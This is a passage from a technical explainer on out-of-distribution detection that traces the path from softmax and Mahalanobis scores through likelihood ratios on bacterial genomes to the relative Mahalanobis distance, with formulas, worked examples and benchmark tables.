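# Relative Mahalanobis distance: subtracting a background Gaussian to detect inputs that are new but similar to the training data

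## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance in feature space

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from outside the classes or the domain of a model's training data. An older score for this task, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from the known classes, using the numbers that a trained network computes from the input rather than the raw pixels or letters. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) proposed a corrected score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the input's distance to one "background" Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels.

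A classifier needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs because its output has no "none of the above" option. A network with ten classes gives every picture ten probabilities that add up to one, even if the picture belongs to none of those classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. They warn that a diagnostic model could return a confident wrong answer on a case it should have passed to a doctor. A system that detects such an input can call in a human, switch to a safe state or give no prediction, as Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++*.

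The detector computes a novelty score for each input. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the input as out-of-distribution (OOD); otherwise, it keeps the classifier's answer. From here on, a higher score always means a more novel input, though some researchers report the negative of this score and call it confidence. Developers rarely know beforehand what unfamiliar inputs will look like, so they often set the threshold using only in-distribution data, for instance at the value that lets 95% of those inputs through.

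### The softmax baseline, AUROC and FPR95

The novelty score that takes the least computation uses only the classifier's own output. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treated a low value as a sign of novelty. The MSP can rank inputs usefully even when it is far too high as a measure of confidence. Pure noise received 91%, but genuine digits mostly received higher values, so a high enough threshold can still separate most of them from the noise.

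The usual measure of a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two novel ones score 3 and 5. The novel input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scoring would give 50% on average. MSP got 90% at telling digits from noise.

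A detector with a decent AUROC can still accept too many unfamiliar inputs to be worth deploying. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it house numbers from the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN). MSP reached an AUROC of 89.9%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, it also accepted 67.5% of the house numbers. That 67.5% is the FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

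The meaning of "FPR@95" depends on which class is treated as positive. The widely used benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of the novel ones. The AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

### Features, Gaussians and the Mahalanobis distance

MSP uses only the final probabilities. Just before the output layer, the network has a much more detailed description of the input, a list of numbers called the feature vector. This vector has 512 numbers in the network that Lee and colleagues used and 1,024 in one of the larger models that Müller and Hein examined. Training a classifier tends to gather the feature vectors of each class into a cluster, so an input whose feature vector lies far from every cluster may be novel.

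The distance from an input to a cluster should take the cluster's shape into account. A Gaussian in many dimensions has a centre, given by its mean, and a shape, given by its covariance matrix. The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, longer in the directions where the data vary more. The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, counts a step along a short axis as larger than a step of the same length along a long axis.

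Lee and colleagues brought this distance to the features of deep classifiers. Write $z_i$ for the feature vector of training input $i$, $y_i$ for its label, $N_k$ for the number of training inputs in class $k$, and $N$ for the total. The method first computes a mean for each class and a single covariance for all of them:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^{T}.$$

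Because each deviation runs from an input to its own class mean, $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. It describes how examples of one class differ among themselves, pooled over the classes, and the distances between the class means do not enter into it. For a new input with feature vector $z$, the distance to class $k$ and the final score are

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad \mathrm{MD}(z)=\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z).$$

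This is the square of what statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. The OOD literature leaves out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

Sharing one covariance matrix among all the classes is a strong assumption, but limited data partly forces it. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes with only 500 training images each. A covariance matrix for 512 features estimated from 500 images has no inverse, so the distance can't be computed with a separate covariance for each class. Pooling all 50,000 images avoids this problem.

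There was also a theoretical reason to expect Gaussians to fit. Suppose the features of each class really do follow a Gaussian with the common covariance $\Sigma$. The log-density of class $k$ at $z$ is then $-\tfrac12\mathrm{MD}_k(z)$ plus a constant, and multiplying out the distance gives

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = z^{T}\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; 2\mu_k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one converts densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, with a weight vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$ and a bias for each class, as in a softmax layer. This does not prove that the features are Gaussian, since a softmax layer can also be used with features that are far from Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues said only that they "might" be. They tested one consequence of the assumption by assigning each test image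 to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier itself.

The term that cancels is important for novelty detection. A softmax layer compares the classes with one another, so its probabilities stay the same when $z$ moves away from all of them equally, even though the Mahalanobis distance increases.

### A worked example in two dimensions

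Take a network with only two features and two equally common classes. The first class has its mean at (0, 0) and the second at (4, 0). Within each class both features have variance 1, and they rise and fall together with covariance 0.8:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two new inputs, A at (1, 1) and B at (−1, 1), both lie at an ordinary distance of √2, about 1.41, from the first mean, and each of their coordinates is one standard deviation from it. The distance from a point $(a,b)$ to the first class is $(a^2-1.6ab+b^2)/0.36$, which gives 0.4/0.36 = 1.1 for A and 3.6/0.36 = 10 for B. The second class is much further from both (41 for A, 94 for B), so the final scores are 1.1 for A and 10 for B.

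The ninefold difference comes from the tilt of the cloud. Its long axis runs along (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and its short axis along (−1, 1), with variance 0.2. A lies on the long axis and B on the short one, so dividing the squared ordinary distance, 2, by the variance along each point's axis gives 1.1 and 10 again. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, 95% of points fall within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5.99 from the mean, so a threshold of 5.99 would accept A and reject B. Neither of B's features is unusual by itself, but B breaks the pattern of the class, in which the two features go up and down together.

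MSP does not flag B. The matching softmax classifier assigns both points to the first class with a probability above 99.9999%, and the probability is slightly higher for B because B lies further from the second class.

In a real network, the distance is a sum over hundreds of such axes. If the Gaussian assumption holds, each axis contributes about 1 on average for a familiar input measured from its own class mean, so a score around 500 is ordinary with 512 features. A score is informative only when compared with the scores of other inputs.

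### What the 2018 detector achieved

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the plain distance. The first nudges each input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance before scoring it, which in their experiments separated familiar from novel inputs better. The second computes the distance at several layers of the network and combines the results in a weighted sum. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the novel data, they obtained the following results (ODIN is a refinement of MSP that also nudges the input):

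| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| With nudged inputs | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| With both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The plain distance beat MSP but lost to ODIN, so the refinements accounted for much of the headline result. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of those refinements on 1,000 images from the unfamiliar dataset itself. When they tuned on artificially perturbed training-domain images instead, the full method's FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. This was still far better than MSP, and it is the fairer estimate for anyone who cannot collect the novel inputs in advance.

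Most later work dropped the refinements. Müller and Hein describe a general move to the features just before the logits, and *MahaVar* (2026) still introduces the detector with the same class means and pooled covariance. This form has no settings to tune and works on any trained classifier without retraining, which probably explains much of its popularity.

The choice of test data also inflated the detector's results. Besides SVHN, the novel inputs for the CIFAR networks were images shrunk from TinyImageNet and LSUN. Zhang and colleagues later excluded resized versions of these datasets from their benchmark because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial. None of the OOD tests used a network trained on one CIFAR dataset with the other as the novel inputs, which is a much harder problem.

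### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Far-OOD (out-of-distribution) data differ plainly from the training data. The standard example is a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has photographs of cats, trucks and other objects, and tested on SVHN, which has images of house numbers. Near-OOD data resemble the training data in content and style. In the standard example, a network learns the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, which include mammals, flowers and vehicles, and must then flag the cats, ships and automobiles of CIFAR-10 as new. Both datasets come from the same larger pool of small images, so the general look of an image does little to show which dataset it belongs to.

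Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) report in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that several methods had reached an AUROC close to 99% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, while the best earlier result on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was around 85%. They also tried the CIFAR task themselves, picking CIFAR-10 images out of a mixture of the two datasets, and scored 96%. The test was informal and wasn't meant to measure the best a person can do, but it suggests that some of the images are hard for people to tell apart. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found a similar gap between near and far inputs in text. MSP, applied to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, reached an AUROC of 80% on tweets but only 61% on blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers.

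Near-OOD inputs probably also matter more in practice than far-OOD ones. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a diagnostic system will often meet patients with an unusual combination of diseases, but rarely a completely broken sensor. A recent system for screening drugs for toxicity has to handle both kinds. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a network to label healthy tissue and common lesions in slides of mouse liver, and used the Mahalanobis distance to flag everything else. They left apoptosis (the death of single cells) out of the training data as the near-OOD case, and staining or processing artefacts as the far-OOD case. The system classified 89.4% of these findings as "unknown" and 0.16% of diseased tissue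 as healthy. Each class needed its own threshold because distances varied strongly across healthy tissue and the known lesions.

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, classified out-of-distribution (OOD) data as near if they differ from the training data only in what they show, and as far if they also differ in visual domain. This works for CIFAR but works badly for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so diverse that almost any new object resembles one of them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same division. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard for the detectors tried so far", so the finding that near-OOD detection is harder there follows from how the datasets were sorted.

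Measuring the distance between datasets would avoid this circular reasoning. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared datasets in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. SVHN, the standard example of a far-OOD dataset, fell in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR.

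The Mahalanobis distance does well on far-OOD inputs but, as Ren and colleagues report, often fails on near-OOD ones. The features can be part of the problem. Winkens and colleagues give a toy example in which two classes differ only in their first coordinate, and novel points differ from both classes only in the second. A network trained only to separate the classes doesn't need the second coordinate and may discard it. If it does, no distance computed from the features can detect the novel points. A detector can also miss a novel input whose features do distinguish it, if only a few directions show the difference and they contribute little to a sum over hundreds. A better score can fix this second problem without retraining the network.

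## 2019 and 2020: bacterial genomes and the first background models

Correcting a novelty score for a background began with work on bacterial DNA, two years before the relative Mahalanobis distance. A laboratory can diagnose an infection such as sepsis by sequencing the DNA in a blood sample and using a classifier to assign each fragment to a known group of bacteria. But biologists keep discovering new groups, and *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to groups nobody has identified. A classifier has to assign each of these sequences to one of its known classes.

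### The genomics benchmark

Ren and colleagues built a benchmark that reproduces this situation. They downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes from a public database, labeled each by genus (a group of closely related species), and split the genera by date of discovery. Ten genera discovered before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*, became the in-distribution classes. Sixty genera discovered from 2011 to 2015 served as OOD data for choosing settings, and another sixty, discovered from 2016 onwards, served as OOD data for the final test. The in-distribution test sequences came from genomes that appeared after the start of 2016 but belonged to the same ten genera, so no genome is in both the training set and the test set.

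They cut the genomes into fragments of 250 base pairs, a common length for sequencing machines, and drew 100,000 fragments per class at random. Each fragment is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. This is a near-OOD task because the new genera are scattered among the known ones in the bacterial family tree.

### Why the raw likelihood failed

One way to detect novelty without class labels is to train a generative model, which assigns a probability (the likelihood) to a whole input, and to flag inputs with a low likelihood. Ren and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence letter by letter and predicts each letter from the ones before it. The log-likelihood of a fragment $x$ is then a sum over its letters:

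$$\log p(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{250}\log p(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}).$$

The network predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned something about the ten genera. But its likelihood reached an AUROC of only 62.6% as a novelty score.

The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and similar groups tend to have similar values, so it is a poor guide to whether a genus is new. A fragment from an unknown genus could get a higher likelihood than one from a known genus just because of its GC-content, even if it contained none of the patterns typical of the known genera.

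The same failure is easier to see in images. PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, was trained on pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) but assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST). Using likelihood to detect the digits gave an AUROC of 8.9%, far worse than guessing. Long runs of black pixels are very easy to predict, and the digits have more of them. An image's share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood.

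### Dividing by a background model

The remedy was a second model with the same architecture that learns only the background. To train it, Ren and colleagues imitated genetic mutation by replacing each letter in the training sequences with a random one at a fixed probability, the mutation rate. This disrupts long patterns but hardly changes the overall composition. At a mutation rate of 10%, a genome with a GC-content of 70% still has 68%, but a pattern of twenty letters survives intact about one time in five. Optionally, they also penalised large weights during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise detail.

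The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood $p$ from the main model and the likelihood $p_0$ from the background model, and a low ratio indicates novelty:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}=\log p(x)-\log p_0(x).$$

Suppose that every input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a "semantic" part $x_S$, which holds the patterns specific to the known classes, and that the two parts are independent. Each likelihood is then a product of two factors, and the ratio becomes

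$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\big[\log p(x_B)-\log p_0(x_B)\big]+\big[\log p(x_S)-\log p_0(x_S)\big].$$

If both models have learned the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and only the semantic part remains. The main model assigns this part a higher likelihood on familiar inputs, because the noise kept the background model from learning their semantic patterns.

In an invented example, the main model gives a familiar fragment a log-likelihood of −200 for its background and −50 for its patterns, or −250 in total. The background model gives it −200 and −80, or −280 in total. Both models give a novel fragment with a more predictable composition −150 and −80, or −230 in total. The novel fragment looks more familiar by raw likelihood, but the log-likelihood ratio is 30 for the familiar fragment and 0 for the novel one, so the ratio ranks them correctly.

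The division into two independent parts is an idealisation, since nobody can mark which letters of a genome are background. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave an explanation that does without it. For inputs from any distribution $Q$, the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{H}(Q).$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits these inputs, and the entropy $\mathrm{H}(Q)$ measures how unpredictable they are in themselves. Simple inputs have low entropy, so they can get a high likelihood even from a model that fits them badly. The entropy does not depend on the model, so subtracting the same expression for $p_0$ removes it and leaves $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_0)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$, the amount by which the main model fits the inputs better than the background model does. The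 entropy cancels exactly only on average, not for each input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem trace the use of likelihood ratios for novelty detection back to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

### What the ratio achieved

On the genomes, the ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 73.2% with mutations alone, and to 75.5% with both mutations and the penalty on large weights. The table compares the ratio with other scores, including one from an ensemble that averages the predictions of twenty separately trained classifiers.

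| Score (AUROC) | Known vs new genera | Clothes vs digits | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 62.6% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 75.5% | 99.4% | 93.0% |
| MSP | 63.4% | 73.4% | 91.0% |
| ODIN (adapted for genomes) | 69.7% | 75.2% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 69.5% | 85.7% | 94.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.5% | 94.2% | 72.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance came second on the clothes but was hardly better than guessing on the genomes. Ren and colleagues suggested that this was because digits are quite distinct from clothes, while the new genera are interlaced with the known ones. (With a similar classifier, the relative Mahalanobis distance later reached 69.0%, as Ren and colleagues reported in 2021.)

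They also checked whether closer relatives are harder to detect. For each new genus, they measured the genetic distance to the nearest known genus by comparing how often short sequences of letters occur in the two genomes. This distance had a correlation of 0.57 with the likelihood ratio's AUROC. *Moorea*, at a distance of 0.293, reached 90.4%. The ratio was almost useless for *Leclercia* and *Lelliottia*, the two genera closest to the known ones, with AUROCs of only 51.4% and 53.5%. The ensemble scored 80.7% and 86.6% on these two, but it fell below 50% on five other genera, and its correlation with genetic distance was only 0.28. The ratio had the higher overall AUROC, but it did much worse than the ensemble on some genera, including the two nearest.

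Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019) acknowledged in a blog post, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, that the method was not yet accurate enough for real applications. Better features later helped about as much as the ratio had. Fort and colleagues pre-trained a transformer by having it fill in masked letters, then fine-tuned it on the ten known genera. The AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 64.8% with a convolutional network to 77.5% with the transformer, although the pre-training data included unlabelled sequences from the validation set. When they also trained a small classifier on up to 100 examples of each new test genus, the AUROC reached 88.5%.

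The raw likelihood can be good enough if the new DNA is plainly different from the training data. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model trained on wastewater DNA. Its prediction error clearly separated wastewater DNA from human, mouse and random sequences, though none of these comparisons tests near-OOD detection.

### Objections to the background model

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, raised two objections. First, the background model has two settings to tune, the mutation rate and the strength of the penalty. Second, the first bracket in the formula above cancels only if both models capture the background equally well.

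The tuning results of Ren and colleagues partly support the first objection. On the validation genera, the AUROC ranged from 55.1% to 77.5% depending on the settings. The background model is nearly a copy of the main one if there is too little noise, and it learns nothing useful if there is too much. But seventeen of the twenty combinations gave more than 69.5%, and tuning on artificially mutated sequences led to the same settings as tuning on real unknown genera. The AUROC varied more for images, from 35.8% to 79.8% when pictures of letters were the validation data for the clothes model. The second objection is harder to test, because it would require knowing which part of an input is the background.

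Serrà and colleagues replaced the background model with an ordinary file compressor. A compressor such as PNG produces a short file for a simple image and a long one for a complex image. A compressed length of $L(x)$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, so the compressor can take the place of $p_0$ without any training. The novelty score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x),$$

with both terms divided by the number of pixel values. With the compressor FLIF and a generative model called Glow, this reached 95.0% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The score has no numerical settings, but the choice of compressor can matter just as much. PNG gave only 78.7% on the same task, and for clothes against digits the result was 99.7% with FLIF and 49.3% with JPEG2000. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD task, FLIF gave 73.6% with Glow and 53.5% with PixelCNN++.

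Another option is to learn the background from a much broader collection of real data. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) takes the ratio between a model of the training images and a model of 80 Million Tiny Images, a general collection of small pictures. This avoids artificial noise but requires a suitable collection. The main complaint is still that one has to find out what the background is and train a second model for it. For this reason, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, concludes that the ratio does not fully solve the problem.

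### Which directions carry the signal

The Mahalanobis distance needs no generative model and worked very well on far-OOD images. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found this puzzling because its main assumption, that all classes have the same covariance, looked wrong. A softmax layer compares classes by inner products, so the angle of a feature vector largely determines its class. Each class therefore tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction, which gives the classes different covariances.

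To find out where the signal came from, they divided the distance into separate directions. The eigenvectors $v_i$ of the within-class covariance are the axes of its ellipsoid, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$. With $D$ features, and with $\mu$ for the nearest class mean, the distance is

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad y_i=v_i^{T}(z-\mu).$$

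Kamoi and Kobayashi defined two variants. The partial Mahalanobis distance adds up only the terms for a chosen set of axes, such as those with the largest or the smallest variance. The marginal Mahalanobis distance ignores the class labels and measures the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$\mathrm{MD}_0(z)=(z-\mu_0)^{T}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

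They tested both on a network with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the novel data.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full distance | 93.92% |
| Partial, 9 axes with the largest variance | 88.09% |
| Partial, the other 503 axes | 94.05% |
| Marginal, all axes | 93.92% |
| Marginal, without the 9 axes of largest variance | 93.94% |

Leaving out the nine largest axes did no harm, even though they account for about 70% of the variance. Omitting the class labels was also harmless.

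The remaining 503 axes are almost useless for telling the classes apart. A simple classifier using only the nine largest axes of the marginal Gaussian was 94.1% accurate, as accurate as one using all 512. With only the other 503, its accuracy fell to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. These results correspond to the last row of the table, because the axes of the marginal Gaussian differ from those of the within-class covariance. In that row, the detector reached almost 94% using features that contribute little to classification.

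This contradicted the usual account of the distance as a form of classification confidence. If the distance and ODIN draw on different information, combining them should help, and in most tests it did. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on LSUN, with settings chosen on SVHN, the marginal distance scored 88.1%, ODIN 81.1% and the combination 96.9%. But in one test with CIFAR-100, adding ODIN lowered the marginal distance's score from 85.1% to 70.0%.

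Class labels did help detect some subtler changes. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Against the DeepFool attack on a CIFAR-100 network, the full method scored 85.3% and the version without class labels scored 73.5%.

Kamoi and Kobayashi worked mainly with far-OOD data, and house numbers were the only novel images in their comparison of the axes. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in general appearance. A classifier can ignore that difference, so it makes sense that it appears along axes that do not separate the classes. A new bacterial genus does not differ so obviously from the known ones. The likelihood ratio had improved detection by cancelling what familiar and novel inputs have in common, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi had found nearly all of the signal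 in features that the known classes share. In 2020 it was still unclear whether an input that is new but similar to the training data stands out in the directions that separate the known classes or in the others. In 2021 Ren and colleagues tested both variants on a near-OOD task, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

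## 2021: subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian

The marginal distance, which ignores the class labels, had matched the full Mahalanobis distance at detecting house numbers. Ren and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 it reached an AUROC of only 52.9%, hardly better than guessing, while the full distance reached 75.0%. The partial distance reached 79.7% when they kept only the 76 axes of largest variance, but it got worse when they removed the largest axes and kept the rest. Most of the near-OOD signal therefore lay along high-variance axes, the kind that Kamoi and Kobayashi had been able to drop without loss when detecting house numbers.

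Ren and colleagues then used the marginal distance differently, subtracting it from the Mahalanobis distance to get the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). Even a score that barely separates familiar from novel inputs can be worth subtracting from a better score if it rises and falls with the noise in that score. They presented RMD at a workshop on uncertainty and robustness at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning.

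### Computing the score

The method works on any trained classifier and needs only the feature vectors $z_i$ of the training inputs and their labels. It has four steps.

1. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class and the pooled within-class covariance $\Sigma$, exactly as for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.
2. Ignore the labels and fit one background Gaussian to the same feature vectors. Its mean $\mu_0$ is the average of all $N$ vectors. To get its covariance $\Sigma_0$, use the formula for $\Sigma$ but measure every deviation from $\mu_0$ instead of from the class mean.

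3. For a new input with feature vector $z$, compute the distance $\mathrm{MD}_k(z)$ to each class and the distance $\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$ to the background Gaussian, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)=\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

4. Take the smallest value over the classes as the novelty score:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=\min_k \mathrm{RMD}_k(z).$$

The background distance is the same for every class, so subtracting it never changes which class is nearest. One can therefore find the smallest Mahalanobis distance and then subtract $\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$. Each new input needs only one extra distance, so a hundred classes require 101 distances instead of 100.

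Unlike a Mahalanobis distance, the RMD can be negative, and it is usually close to zero for familiar inputs. Over the training data, the average distance of an input from its own class mean is exactly $D$, the number of features, because $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those same deviations. The average distance to the background Gaussian is also $D$, for the same reason. The two averages cancel, whether the network has 512 features or 1,024.

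The two-feature network from the earlier example shows the effect on single points. Its classes have means at (0, 0) and (4, 0), so the overall mean is (2, 0). Each class mean lies 2 away from it along the first feature, which adds 2² = 4 to that feature's variance and changes nothing else:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_0=\begin{pmatrix}5 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

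Point A at (1, 1), which fits the pattern of the first class, has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.1 and a background distance of 1.7, so its RMD is −0.6. Point B at (−1, 1), which breaks the pattern, has distances of 10 and 4.3, so its RMD is 5.7. The ranking is the same as before because, with only two features, there is little noise for the subtraction to remove.

The change takes only a few lines of code. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.rmd*, part of an open-source library of detectors, reuses the existing Mahalanobis detector and adds the background mean, the background covariance and the subtraction. Neither this code nor the detector it builds on, in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, divides the covariances by $N$, so all the distances are $N$ times smaller than in the formulas above. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a score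 of 50 becomes 0.001. The ranking of inputs stays the same because both distances shrink by the same factor, but a threshold chosen using the formulas won't work with the code's scores.

### The score as a likelihood ratio

The idea came from the likelihood ratio that Ren and colleagues had used on bacterial genomes in 2019, and the RMD is itself a likelihood ratio. Let $p_k$ be the density of the Gaussian for class $k$ and $p_0$ the density of the background Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is

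$$\log p_k(z)=-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|-\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where the determinant $|\Sigma|$ grows with the volume of the Gaussian's ellipsoid. The same formula holds for $p_0$, with $\mathrm{MD}_0$ and $\Sigma_0$. Subtracting one from the other removes the last term, and multiplying by −2 gives

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)=-2\log\frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)}+\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

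Ren and colleagues call the two scores equivalent. Linderman and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, write out the factor of 2 and the constant. They subtract in the other order, so their signs are reversed. Neither the factor nor the constant affects the ranking, since both are the same for every input and every class.

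The constant does matter when interpreting a single score, because an RMD of zero does not mean that the input is equally likely under the class and the background. In the two-feature example, the constant is log(4.36/0.36), or about 2.5, so a point is more likely under the class than under the background whenever its RMD is below 2.5. Point A is 4.8 times as likely under the first class as under the background, and point B is a fifth as likely.

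The 2019 ratio needed a second generative model trained on mutated sequences. For the RMD, Ren and colleagues instead obtain the background by dropping the class labels. The background Gaussian still captures how the features vary over the whole training set, but not where one class ends and another begins. There is no noise level to tune, and the only extra training is computing one more mean and covariance.

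The densities in the ratio also do not have to be Gaussian. Ren and colleagues tried a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a more flexible density, on the same CIFAR features. Using the class densities alone gave an AUROC of 76.1%, and dividing by a background flow raised it to 78.3%. The flow was slightly better than Gaussians without the correction and worse than Gaussians with it, so subtracting the background helped more than using a more flexible density.

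### What went wrong on CIFAR

To find out why the Mahalanobis distance failed on near-OOD images, Ren and colleagues split it into one term per axis of the within-class covariance, as Kamoi and Kobayashi had done. They averaged each term separately over test images from CIFAR-100, the dataset the network was trained on, and from CIFAR-10, which it was not trained on.

The new images had clearly larger terms along the 120 axes with the most variance. This type of network, a Wide ResNet 28-10, has 640 features, and along the other 520 axes the two sets of images had similar averages. Those 520 terms still count towards the total, and their sum varies at random from image to image, which can easily hide the difference in the first 120. The AUROC of the full sum was 74.98%.

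They then fitted a one-dimensional background Gaussian along each axis and subtracted its distance. The contributions of the later axes dropped almost to zero, while the first 120 continued to separate the two datasets. The RMD raised the AUROC to 81.08%. (Their main results table has 74.91% and 81.01% for the same comparison.) This axis-by-axis description is slightly simplified, because the full background Gaussian also accounts for correlations between the axes.

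Ren and colleagues conjectured that the first 120 axes hold discriminative features, which differ between the known classes and also between known and new ones, and that the remaining axes hold features common to all the images. If so, one could also drop the later axes, as the partial distance does, but then one has to choose how many axes to keep. Ren and colleagues tried every possible number on the test data, which a real user couldn't do, and the best result was the 79.72% with 76 axes. The RMD did somewhat better without requiring this choice.

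### A simulation with one informative feature

To test the conjecture, Ren and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which they knew which feature carried the signal. Each data point has 1,024 independent features, all with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two known classes differ only in the first feature, which has a mean of −1 in one class and +1 in the other. They drew 10,000 training points and 100 test points from each class. The novel inputs are 100 points with a mean of −3 in the first feature and 100 with a mean of +3. The other 1,023 features have a mean of zero in both known and novel inputs.

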